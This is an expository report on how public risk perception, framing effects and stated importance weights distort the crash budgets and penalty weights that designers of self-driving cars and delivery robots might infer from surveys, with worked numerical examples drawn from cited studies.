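Fox-Glassman and Weber also calculated an acceptable level of risk for each hazard by dividing its risk score by the improvement people wanted. For motor vehicles this gives 50/7.9, or about 6.3. Dread did not significantly predict that level. Unfamiliar hazards did have lower acceptable levels, but this doesn't necessarily show a demand for extra safety, because people had also given those hazards lower risk scores, and dividing a lower score gives a lower result. With only 75 people and 30 hazards, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the evidence that dread makes a hazard seem riskier is stronger than the evidence that it makes people accept less risk.

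The ratings from 2013 give some idea of where a self-driving car might fall:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Old and familiar | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Kills many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dreaded | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Certain to be fatal | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

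The list did not include self-driving cars. Their passengers have about as little control as airline passengers, and the technology is newer than flying, so they would probably rate worse than ordinary cars on control and newness. They should still rate well below nuclear power on the catastrophe scale, because a crash would usually kill a few people at most.

These ratings change over time. Nuclear power was an outlier on unfamiliarity in 1978 but ranked only tenth in 2013. Dread of commercial aviation fell while its accidents and deaths declined. Participants wanted more safety in half of all judgements in 1978, compared with 26 per cent in 2013. The two samples differed and many of the hazards had become safer, so familiarity is not the only possible explanation. Still, a budget taken from a survey at a machine's launch could be stricter than the one the same public would set 20 years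 later.

### One large accident or many small ones

If people dread catastrophes in particular, a designer might consider penalizing a machine more than N times as heavily for an accident that kills N people as for one death. Slovic and colleagues discuss a common proposal that sets the social cost of such an accident at N^a, where a is greater than 1. If a = 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 251 separate deaths, so a machine with this penalty would let up to 251 people die one at a time to prevent it. Slovic and colleagues note more generally that resources spent on preventing large accidents can't be used to prevent small ones.

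They also doubt that any formula based only on deaths can capture how society reacts. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor killed nobody immediately, and researchers expected few if any later cancers, but it affected the structure and viability of the whole nuclear industry. They hypothesize that people treat an accident in a poorly understood technology as information about future trouble.

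If that is right, a strong reaction to a machine's first fatal crash may be partly reasonable, because the machine has a short record, so one crash reveals a lot about how safe it is. The crash is evidence that future crashes are more likely than people thought, so the designer should revise the estimated crash rate. Raising k in response would be a mistake, because the harm of each crash is the same as before.

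### Emotion and insensitivity to probability

Strong feelings may also change how people use probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found that people preferred an unemotional prize to an emotional one when both were certain, but preferred the emotional one when the chance of winning was low. This reversal is inconsistent with both expected utility and prospect theory, which give equally likely prizes the same weight, so the preferred prize should stay the same at any probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs their emotions. The mere possibility of the outcome has a large effect, and making it more likely adds little.

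This finding has not held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated the test and found a small difference in the opposite direction (standardised effect size d = −0.08). FORRT's online atlas of replications records this result under *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The replication tested only attractive outcomes, so it leaves open whether fear has the effect that Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed. Some separate evidence suggests a similar effect for unpleasant outcomes, since people were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with real foul smells than when they gambled with the sums they would have paid to avoid those smells.

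Even a modest loss of sensitivity to probability would greatly change the penalty a designer infers. In the earlier example, a person whose true crash penalty was 20 weighted probabilities by Prelec's curve with γ = 0.65, and the designer inferred a penalty of 241. Suppose that a more frightening kind of crash, no worse in her view, lowers her γ to 0.5. Her indifference point falls to about 1 in 8,400, and the inferred penalty rises to about 8,400. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured γ for fatal crashes, but a designer who infers the penalty k from an indifference point cannot tell a worse outcome from a more frightening one.

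### What people demand of self-driving cars

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested two explanations for why people demand such high safety from self-driving cars. They ran three studies and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The first explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a human or better, which earlier researchers had found in medical diagnosis and in predictions of students' performance. The second is overconfidence. Most people believe they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver may seem to them more dangerous than driving themselves.

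The first study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half said how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. They answered on a slider where 0 meant the average driver's accident rate, 50 meant half that rate and 100 meant no accidents at all. All participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them.

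The median respondent thought 66 per cent of accidents would disappear. Only 11 per cent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. People who considered themselves safer than the car on offer were much less likely to accept it. At the 50, 75 and 90 per cent safety levels, their odds of accepting were about a quarter of everyone else's.

Slightly fewer people would have accepted a human driver at the level of safety that produced the 11 per cent figure, so the figure is not evidence of distrust of machines. People clearly preferred human drivers only at the 75 and 90 per cent levels. Since people ride with average drivers all the time, the low figure probably also reflects how they answer hypothetical questions with a slider.

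The scale had another flaw, because nobody could describe themselves as worse than average. Shariff and colleagues also suspected that many people had read it as a ranking of drivers, so in the second study they asked 896 Americans for percentiles, where 75 meant safer than 75 per cent of drivers. The median respondent claimed to be at the 76th percentile. At all but the lowest levels of safety, people were less willing to ride with the machine than with an equally safe human. At the very bottom of the ranking, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car, but only one would have ridden with a human driver.

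The third study was an experiment with 1,925 people recruited online in May 2018. Half of them first read that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be at the 79th percentile of safety and a human driver at the 68th. Those who had read about overconfidence rated their own driving at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the other half, and they also demanded less safety from human drivers. The safety they demanded from self-driving cars was not detectably different.

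This result counts against overconfidence as a cause of people's demands on machines, because the experiment tested the cause directly and found no clear effect for self-driving cars. The link in the two surveys could instead come from how people use sliders. They gave both answers on similar scales from 0 to 100, and someone who moves one slider far to the right may do the same with the next.

The term "algorithm aversion" describes the remaining 11-point gap between machine and human but does not really explain it. Shariff and colleagues cite a review which found that people trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over its decisions. Lack of control is also part of dread, so algorithm aversion and dread may overlap, but none of the three studies measured dread. The date of the experiment may also matter, because a self-driving Uber had killed someone earlier in 2018,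 and the share of Americans telling the American Automobile Association that they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in October 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018.

### When a safety device does the harm

Shariff and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that harsh reactions also come from betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people hurts them. In experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in 2003, participants awarded larger punitive damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to victims of one caused by a refrigerator.

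Some participants would even accept more danger to avoid a betrayal. They preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of directly causing harm. The second vaccine reduces the chance of failure by one percentage point, 100 times the chance of direct harm it adds. Under expected utility, a person who prefers the first must regard being harmed by a vaccine as at least 100 times worse than receiving one that doesn't work. Part of that factor may be sensible, because many people with a useless vaccine never catch the disease. Part may come from overweighting a probability as small as 0.01 per cent. A designer who used this choice to set k would include the whole factor in the penalty.

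Companies often present self-driving cars as a safety technology, so their crashes could feel like betrayals. Shariff and colleagues warn that promises to eliminate 90 per cent or more of road deaths could worsen the public's reaction to each death. A company's advertising could therefore reduce the risk people will accept from its cars.

### What a demanded safety level does to the budget

If the average human driver has c crashes per trip and people want a machine to be at least x per cent safer, the budget is

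d = (1 − x/100) × c.

Suppose for illustration that c is 1 crash in 1000 trips.

| Demand | Times safer than the average driver | Budget d, in crashes per 1000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% safer | 2 | 0.5 |
| 75% safer | 4 | 0.25 |
| 90% safer | 10 | 0.1 |
| 99% safer | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100% safer | No finite number | 0 |

Small movements near the top of the slider have large effects. Moving from 90 to 99 cuts the budget by nine-tenths, while moving from 50 to 59 cuts it by less than a fifth. Anyone who sets the slider to 100 is in effect telling the car to stay parked, even if they don't intend to.

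A percentile can't go into this formula. The 79th percentile sets how many drivers the car must beat, but the number of crashes it may have depends on how widely drivers differ. The choice of c is also open to dispute. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, cars more than 20 years old and dangerous weather. A new robotaxi on good roads at low speed should easily beat that average. Demanding a car 90 per cent safer than average is therefore less extreme than it sounds, because the car's advantage would be smaller over a sober driver in a modern car on the same roads.

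A strict budget can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a self-driving car crashes 0.5 times per 1000 trips, half as often as the average driver in the example. It can drive every day under a budget of 0.9 crashes per 1000 trips, but only one day in five under a budget of 0.1. If its owner drives on the other four days and crashes at the average rate, there will be 0.9 crashes per 1000 trips in total, compared with 0.5 if the car drove every day.

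RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quantifies a similar trade-off for the whole United States. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and improve until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators require near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

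These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the early start date has already passed. The researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, examined 500 scenarios in all. Earlier introduction saved more lives in the long run in every one of them, and in most of them in the short run too. The model assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more miles. If developers could learn nearly as much from simulation or small test fleets, waiting would cost fewer lives. (Kalra's spouse co-founded a company that makes self-driving vehicles; RAND discloses this and states that it did not influence the work.)

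Public reaction could also change the calculation. Kalra warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life over time. Kalra thinks the best time for deployment is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Regulators may therefore have to plan around a demand for extra safety even when it began as a bias.

### Why the average is not enough

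Koopman argues that people are not simply irrational when they want more than better average safety. He imagines a country where self-driving cars replace all human drivers and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Under a budget on total deaths, this would be a great success, but Koopman thinks the public would reject it, with good reason. In a milder version, robotaxi passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but people who cannot afford the rides face a much higher risk than before.

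Respondents may thus demand extra safety partly because they care about who gets hurt and how, which they cannot express when asked only about average safety. Raising the required average from 50 to 90 per cent would address that concern poorly, because it would keep useful cars off the road and could still leave the remaining deaths concentrated among pedestrians.

Koopman proposes several separate requirements, all of which a car must meet. It must cause no more overall harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, must not shift substantial risk onto any identifiable group of road users, and must obey traffic rules unless it has a good reason not to. It must also drive defensively as well as a competent professional does, and have no unresolved defects of the kind that would lead to a recall. In the notation used here, the single limit C(π) ≤ d becomes several, C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂ and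 so on, perhaps one for all crashes and another for crashes that injure pedestrians. He objects to combining these harms into one weighted score because a large enough gain for passengers could then outweigh any loss to pedestrians.

Any one of the separate limits can also keep a car off the road even if it would have reduced total deaths. But separate limits let a designer ask people about each harm individually, so that worry about children at crossings does not tighten the limit on minor collisions in car parks.

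## Does the wording of a risk question change the answer?

Even when a designer asks about each harm separately, two descriptions of the same risk can get very different answers. Psychologists call such a description a frame. Designers can't avoid choosing a frame, because they have to state a risk over some period, for some group of people and in some number format.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most (72 per cent) chose to save 200 for certain. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the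 other, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain outcome.

Prospect theory explains the switch as a change in reference point. The word "saved" leads people to count survivors as gains from 600 deaths, and the word "die" leads them to count deaths as losses from zero deaths. Since each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, people choose the certain option when they are counting gains and the gamble when they are counting losses.

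This matters for any machine that could hurt many people at once. Let h(n) be the penalty for n deaths, with h(0) = 0. Preferring 400 certain deaths to the gamble implies that h(400) is less than 2/3 of h(600), so the penalty grows faster than the number of deaths. Preferring the gamble implies the opposite. Under the proposal to penalise an accident with n deaths by n^a, the "saved" wording would give an a above 1 and the "die" wording an a below 1. A designer who used only one wording could conclude that the public wants an extra penalty for catastrophes or a discount, depending on which wording it was.

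### How large is the effect?

Wording does change the answer, but by less than in the original 1981 study. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem. In those studies, 63 per cent of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41 per cent when it was described as a loss. The gap was 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The standardised effect was 0.60 in the first Many Labs replication project and about 0.61 in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

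Part of the effect comes from describing only half of the outcome. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than the gamble. DeKay (2026) tested this in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios: a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, participants chose the risky option 23.8 per cent of the time in the gain frame and 47.5 per cent in the loss frame. When the descriptions of both options included the good and the bad outcomes, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 per cent.

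Negative wording reversed the effect. Participants chose the risky option 35.2 per cent of the time when the certain option mentioned only those who would not be saved, and 25.5 per cent when it mentioned only those who would not die. Stating how many people are harmed and unharmed therefore removes more than half of the framing effect, but a gap of about 10 points remains.

### Harm avoided and harm caused

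The injuries from a self-driving fleet have two natural reference points, the current number of injuries and zero. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 600 people a year in a city and a fleet replacing them would injure 400. The fleet prevents 200 injuries relative to the current number but causes 400 relative to zero. If people are loss averse with coefficient λ, an injury counts about λ times as much when they see it as one the fleet caused as when they see it as one the fleet failed to prevent.

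A person's reference point can also move during the day. Tversky and Kahneman describe someone at a racetrack who has already lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if the bettor counts from the present, but a more tempting chance to break even if they count from the start of the day. An operator whose delivery robot is an hour late may be in a similar position, and may accept a risk in the evening that they would have refused that morning.

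People also value removing a risk more than reducing it, as probability weighting predicts, and wording can make a reduction look like a removal. An unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman cite described a vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as effective in half of all cases. If half of all collisions with cyclists happen at junctions, a designer could describe the same software as halving collisions with cyclists or as eliminating those at junctions.

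Putting a risk question in "if" form can also change the answer. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75, but preferred a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 to an 8 per cent chance of losing 100. They then described the second pair in two steps. There was a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous virus was involved, and if it was, the choice was between losing 75 lives for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. People now preferred the risk of losing 100, although the overall probabilities were the same. A question about what a car should do if a child runs into the road may therefore get a different answer from one that gives the overall probabilities per trip.

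Splitting a decision into separate questions can lead people to choose a combination they would never choose if they saw it whole. In one problem, 84 per cent of participants preferred a certain $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750, so they are better whether the person wins or loses. When another group saw the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. Designers who ask about each term of a reward function separately could run into the same problem.

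### One trip, a lifetime or a fleet

Every budget covers some period, and people react differently to the same risk over different periods. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, wanted to explain why so few American motorists wore seat belts. They estimated that 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At 800 trips a year, a person makes 40,000 trips in 50 years. If each trip independently has a probability p of harm, the chance of at least one harm in n trips is

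1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 40,000 trips, this gives about 1 per cent for death and 33 per cent for a disabling injury.

The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Only 4 of the 41 people (10 per cent) who saw the single-trip figures thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39 per cent of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. In the single-trip group, 54 per cent supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78 per cent in the lifetime group.

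The numbers alone may not explain this difference, because each group also read an argument. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". The study also measured what people expected to do, not whether they later wore seat belts.

Slovic and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a farm-management game, where players could insure against hazards that had the same expected loss. 73 per cent of players insured against a hazard with a 25 per cent chance, but only 33 per cent insured against one with a 0.2 per cent chance, although that loss would have cost them the farm. These players seem to have neglected the small probability rather than overweighted it. People asked about a single trip could therefore set a loose budget because the risk seems too small to think about, while the same risk added up over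 a lifetime is large enough to worry them.

An imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars shows how much the period changes the figures. If each car made 8,000 trips a year for five years, at the accident rates from the seat-belt study, the fleet would have the following record.

| Period | Trips | Expected deaths | Expected disabling injuries | Chance of at least one disabling injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
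| One car's lifetime | 40,000 | 0.011 | 0.4 | 33% |
| One year of the whole fleet | 8,000,000 | 2.3 | 80 | Almost 100% |

A limit of d expected harms per trip becomes n × d for n trips. A chance P of at least one harm can't be scaled this way, but for rare, independent harms it corresponds to −ln(1 − P) expected harms. If someone accepts a 90 per cent chance of at least one injury in a car's lifetime, the matching limit is 2.3 expected injuries over that lifetime. A designer who entered 0.9 instead would make the limit about 2.6 times too strict.

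### Relative risk and the comparison group

The same new braking system could be described as halving the risk of a crash or as preventing one crash in every million trips. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed over 100 studies of health information and found that relative differences, such as "cuts the risk in half", influence people more than absolute ones. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, cite a study in which 57 per cent of patients would choose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, but only 15 per cent when they read its absolute benefit. They also cite a study of doctors in which 94 per cent called a drug effective when they read the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68 per cent of those who read that it cut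 mortality by two percentage points.

A relative risk also leaves people to guess the starting risk. Farmer and colleagues tested these guesses with a BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers learned that eating mushrooms was linked to a 50 per cent lower risk, and others that the risk was 9 in 100 instead of 19 in 100. Readers of the relative version gave median guesses of 9 and 17 in 100 for the absolute risks, which are close to the true figures. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a median error of 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower.

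Errors of this kind directly affect the penalty for a crash. Suppose people are just willing to accept a trip two minutes longer to halve the crash risk, but the designer cannot tell what starting risk they assumed. If they assumed 1 in 1,000, the change prevents one crash in 2,000 trips, so they value avoiding a crash at 4,000 minutes. If they assumed 1 in 100,000, they value it at 400,000 minutes.

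Absolute figures also have a weakness, because people barely distinguish a risk of one in a million from two in a million, while "double the risk" makes the difference obvious. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* that relative reductions are probably more persuasive than absolute ones, but are uncertain whether they help people decide in line with their own values.

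The question also has to specify whose risk it is. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends naming the group and the time interval, as in "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". If delivery robots injure 8 pedestrians a year in a city of 800,000, the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 per resident. If all 8 are among the 4,000 people who live along the robots' routes, the risk is 1 in 500 for them and zero for everyone else.

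### Percentages and "1 in X"

Even the number format can change how large a risk seems. In experiments with risks as low as 0.1 per cent, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived the same risk as lowest when they read it as a percentage. Perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher for "x in 100", 13 points higher for "x in 1000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". The gap may narrow as risks get smaller. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* reports a similar result from seven experiments, in which a risk like 1 in 200 seemed bigger and more alarming than 5 in 1000.

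In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues report far stronger evidence that formats influence perceptions than that they influence health behaviour. Format still matters to a designer who sets a budget from a questionnaire, because the questionnaire records perceptions.

### What people would pay and what they would demand

Some designers may want to put a monetary value on harm before converting it into a penalty. They can ask how much people would pay to remove a risk (willingness to pay) or how much people would demand to accept it (willingness to accept). The second amount is usually larger.

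Loss aversion predicts that people will demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. Suppose delivery robots expose a pedestrian to a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury each year, and avoiding that risk would be worth $100 to her without loss aversion. Suppose also that she weighs losses λ times as heavily as equal gains, where λ is greater than 1. If she pays to remove the risk, the safety is a gain and the payment is a loss, so the most she would pay, P, satisfies λP = 100. If she is paid to accept the risk, the money is a gain and the risk is a loss, so the least she would accept is A = 100λ. A is therefore λ² times P.

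With λ = 2, she would pay $50 but demand $200. Dividing each sum by 1 in 10,000 gives a price of $500,000 or $2 million per injury. If a completed delivery is worth $10, the penalty k is 50,000 or 200,000. With Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's lower estimates of λ, the ratio between the two sums would be only 1.6 to 2.1. If she regards the payment as ordinary spending rather than a loss, the ratio falls to λ.

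Part of the gap between what a resident would pay to avoid a risk and what she would demand to accept it can be reasonable. Her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can demand, so the two amounts could differ for a severe risk even without loss aversion. A designer who uses willingness to pay may also set a lower penalty in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one. Willingness to accept can instead make the penalty too high. If a resident refuses any sum, the implied penalty is infinite and the robot would never leave the depot.

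Whether to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk or what they would demand to accept it depends largely on what they are entitled to. A company that brings robots to a street that had none is asking residents to take on a new risk, so the sum they would demand seems fairer. If residents are deciding whether to fund an upgrade to robots they already accept, the sum they would pay fits better.

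### People who see through the frame

Some people aren't misled by how a gamble is framed. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each between gambles for real money. In 32 of the choices, students received some money first and could then lose part of it. A student who receives $70 and loses $35 still goes home with $35. Prospect theory treats this as a loss, but a student who sees through the frame treats it as a gain of $35.

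Harrison and Swarthout fitted several theories to each student's choices. Theories based on the amount students would take home fit best for most of them, so the researchers conclude that most people "see the loss frame for what it is, a frame". For many of these students, the best theory still included probability weighting, so the result is evidence against an effect of loss framing, but not against the overweighting of small probabilities.

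The study's method made it hard to classify students under prospect theory, because the theory had to fit a student's choices significantly better than its rivals did, and 100 choices were often too few to show that. Statistical tests on everyone's pooled choices favoured prospect theory. The theory also did better when students had earned the money they stood to lose. People probably think of their own safety as something they already have, which is closer to earned money than to a gift from an experimenter.

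Other conditions weaken framing effects too. In an experiment that Kühberger describes, the usual effect appeared with larger payoffs, but with small ones people took the risk in either frame. Framing also has little effect in persuasive health messages, where early meta-analyses found an effect of about 0.10. However, skill with numbers and style of thinking make no consistent difference, so a designer would not solve the framing problem by choosing numerate respondents.

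Kühberger also doubts that framing effects are irrational. Speakers tend to mention a quantity when it is higher than they expected, so "200 people will be saved" may suggest that 200 is a good result. A resident who reads that a fleet "prevents 200 injuries" could reasonably infer that the company finds this impressive. But if the wording was arbitrary, the answer is still biased for the designer's purpose, because the resident has responded to an unintended hint.

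### One fleet, two budgets

Suppose the company with 1,000 cars asks each of two groups of residents a different question. The answers below are invented. They differ in the same direction as those in the seat-belt study, but the size of the difference isn't based on any study.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Of every 100,000 trips, how many should end without a disabling injury? | How many people may the fleet disable each year? |
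| Typical answer | 99,999 | 8 |
| Budget d per trip | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Injuries allowed per year | 80 | 8 |

If the cars actually cause a disabling injury on 1 trip in 200,000, they will injure 40 people a year at full service. Group A's budget allows every trip, so the matching penalty weight is 0. Group B's budget allows only one trip in five, and the matching weight is 199,999 completed trips per injury.

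The gap between the budgets grows if the company doubles its fleet. Group A's answer then allows 160 injuries a year. Group B's answer, taken literally, still allows 8, so the cars can make only one trip in ten. Residents in group B may have wanted a fixed cap on injuries regardless of fleet size, or they may not have known how many trips the fleet makes.

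## How reliable are penalty weights that people state directly?

Designers can also skip crash probabilities and ask people how important safety is compared with speed or cost. The answers are easy to collect but unreliable as penalty weights. People tend to give a harm nearly the same weight whether the options differ slightly or greatly in that harm. Their weights also depend on how many harms the form lists and on the starting value in the question. Questions that name specific amounts of both the harm and what is traded against it work better, though not perfectly.

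### What a weight has to mean

To help organisations choose between options with several pros and cons, decision analysts often score each option on each attribute, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. On each attribute, the worst option usually scores 0 and the best 100. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, explains that a weight then stands for the importance of going from the worst level of that attribute to the best, not the importance of the attribute in general.

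Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of someone choosing a flat. She values cutting the rent from $300 to $280 as much as cutting the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. If the rent cut is worth 10 points on the rent scale and the distance cut is worth 50 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If 15 and 5 miles are instead the worst and best distances on offer, the same distance cut is worth all 100 points, so rent needs ten times the weight, although she cares about rent and distance as much as before.

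The penalty k works differently, because it applies to one unit of harm and should stay the same whatever the range. If W is the weight of the harm relative to the benefit, then

k = W × (range of the benefit) / (range of the harm).

Suppose a company is choosing between versions of its delivery robots' software that cause between 0 and 10 collisions a year and complete between 50,000 and 60,000 deliveries. A resident says that safety is twice as important as deliveries. If she is comparing the full ranges, avoiding 10 collisions is worth 20,000 deliveries to her, so the penalty k is 2,000 deliveries per collision. The company then drops the most dangerous versions. The rest cause at most 5 collisions, and the range of deliveries is unchanged. Her weight should fall from 2 to 1, because 5 collisions are half as bad as 10. If she still says "twice as important", the company infers a k of 4,000.

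The same mistake can make a bad option win. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Price is scored from 0 for the most expensive car to 10 for the cheapest, so saving $200 earns the full 10 points. The cheapest car therefore wins with 7 points, against 3 for the most expensive, which is better on the other three criteria. If the weight on price is cut to 0.51, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. Fully adjusting for the narrow range of prices would reduce the weight to 0.18.

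Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they combine several rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each objective and adds them with equal weights, but warns that this can be a problem when one objective matters more than another, as with safety and style. Asking people for unequal weights would not be enough to fix this. If the rescaling depends on how much the scores vary, it will stretch small differences in safety between a model's answers, as with the car prices.

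### Do people adjust for the range?

When the range of an attribute changes, people mostly don't adjust its weight enough. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six attributes of flats and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for the weights again. They told students to take ranges into account. Of 40 new weights from 20 students, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. But the required changes were small, often between 5 and 15 per cent of the original weight, so random error could have hidden some sensitivity to range.

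A second experiment made the change harder to miss. The researchers told 34 students that fuel economy was twice as important as weight when choosing among cars that got between 10 and 30 miles per gallon. They then doubled every car's mileage. Fuel economy should now have counted four times as much as weight, but 24 students said that nothing should change, and five gave exactly the right answer.

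These errors rarely affected the final decision. In the first experiment, the best option under the students' new weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. This is somewhat reassuring for a person choosing between five flats, where one is often well ahead. A wrong weight is more likely to change what a learning system does, because the system searches through a vast number of policies, many of them nearly alike.

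The weights people state depend heavily on how the designer asks for them. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of asking. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the problems Fischer used, a choice between jobs with starting salaries ranging from $25,000 to $35,000 and holidays ranging from either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days.

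With direct weighting, people rated the importance of each range. With swing weighting, they compared improvements across the two ranges, saying for example that going from 5 to 25 days of holiday was worth a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000 in salary. With trade-off weighting, they changed one of the numbers, for instance by lowering the top salary, until the two improvements were equally good. If each day of holiday is worth the same, doubling the holiday range should double the weight on holiday relative to salary. Direct weights barely changed, while swing and trade-off weights changed in the right direction but by too little.

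Monat reports Fischer's results on an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Reading the index as the share of the required change that people make gives a rough idea of what would happen to the resident's penalty after the company dropped its most dangerous software.

| Method | Index | Her new weight W (should be 1) | Inferred k (should be 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
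| Direct weighting | 0.12 | 1.88 | 3,760 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2,760 |
| Trade-off weighting | 0.63 to 0.78 | 1.37 to 1.22 | 2,740 to 2,440 |

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little for attribute ranges, with both of the methods tested. The problem was smaller when the weights were estimated by regression than when people were asked for ratios directly. Monat reports that the study's index values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

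Asking the question in money doesn't solve the problem. Baron cites a study in which people said they would pay only 20 per cent more for car safety devices that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for ones that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 and the larger one $120, as Baron supposes for illustration, preventing one injury is worth $2.5 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. If the pattern continued down to a reduction of 0.44 in 100,000, people would pay about $69, or nearly $16 million per injury prevented. The implied price of an injury could rise without limit as the reduction shrank, so a designer could get almost any penalty by choosing the size of the reduction in the question.

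Baron reports that when people rate how bad an injury is compared with a worse outcome, they do not adjust the rating enough if that outcome changes. Suppose someone thinks losing the sight of one eye is 40 per cent as bad as going blind, and going blind is 50 per cent as bad as dying. To be consistent, they should rate losing the sight of one eye as 20 per cent as bad as dying, but adjusting too little would make their rating higher. Minor injuries could therefore get too large a penalty on a form that compares every injury with death.

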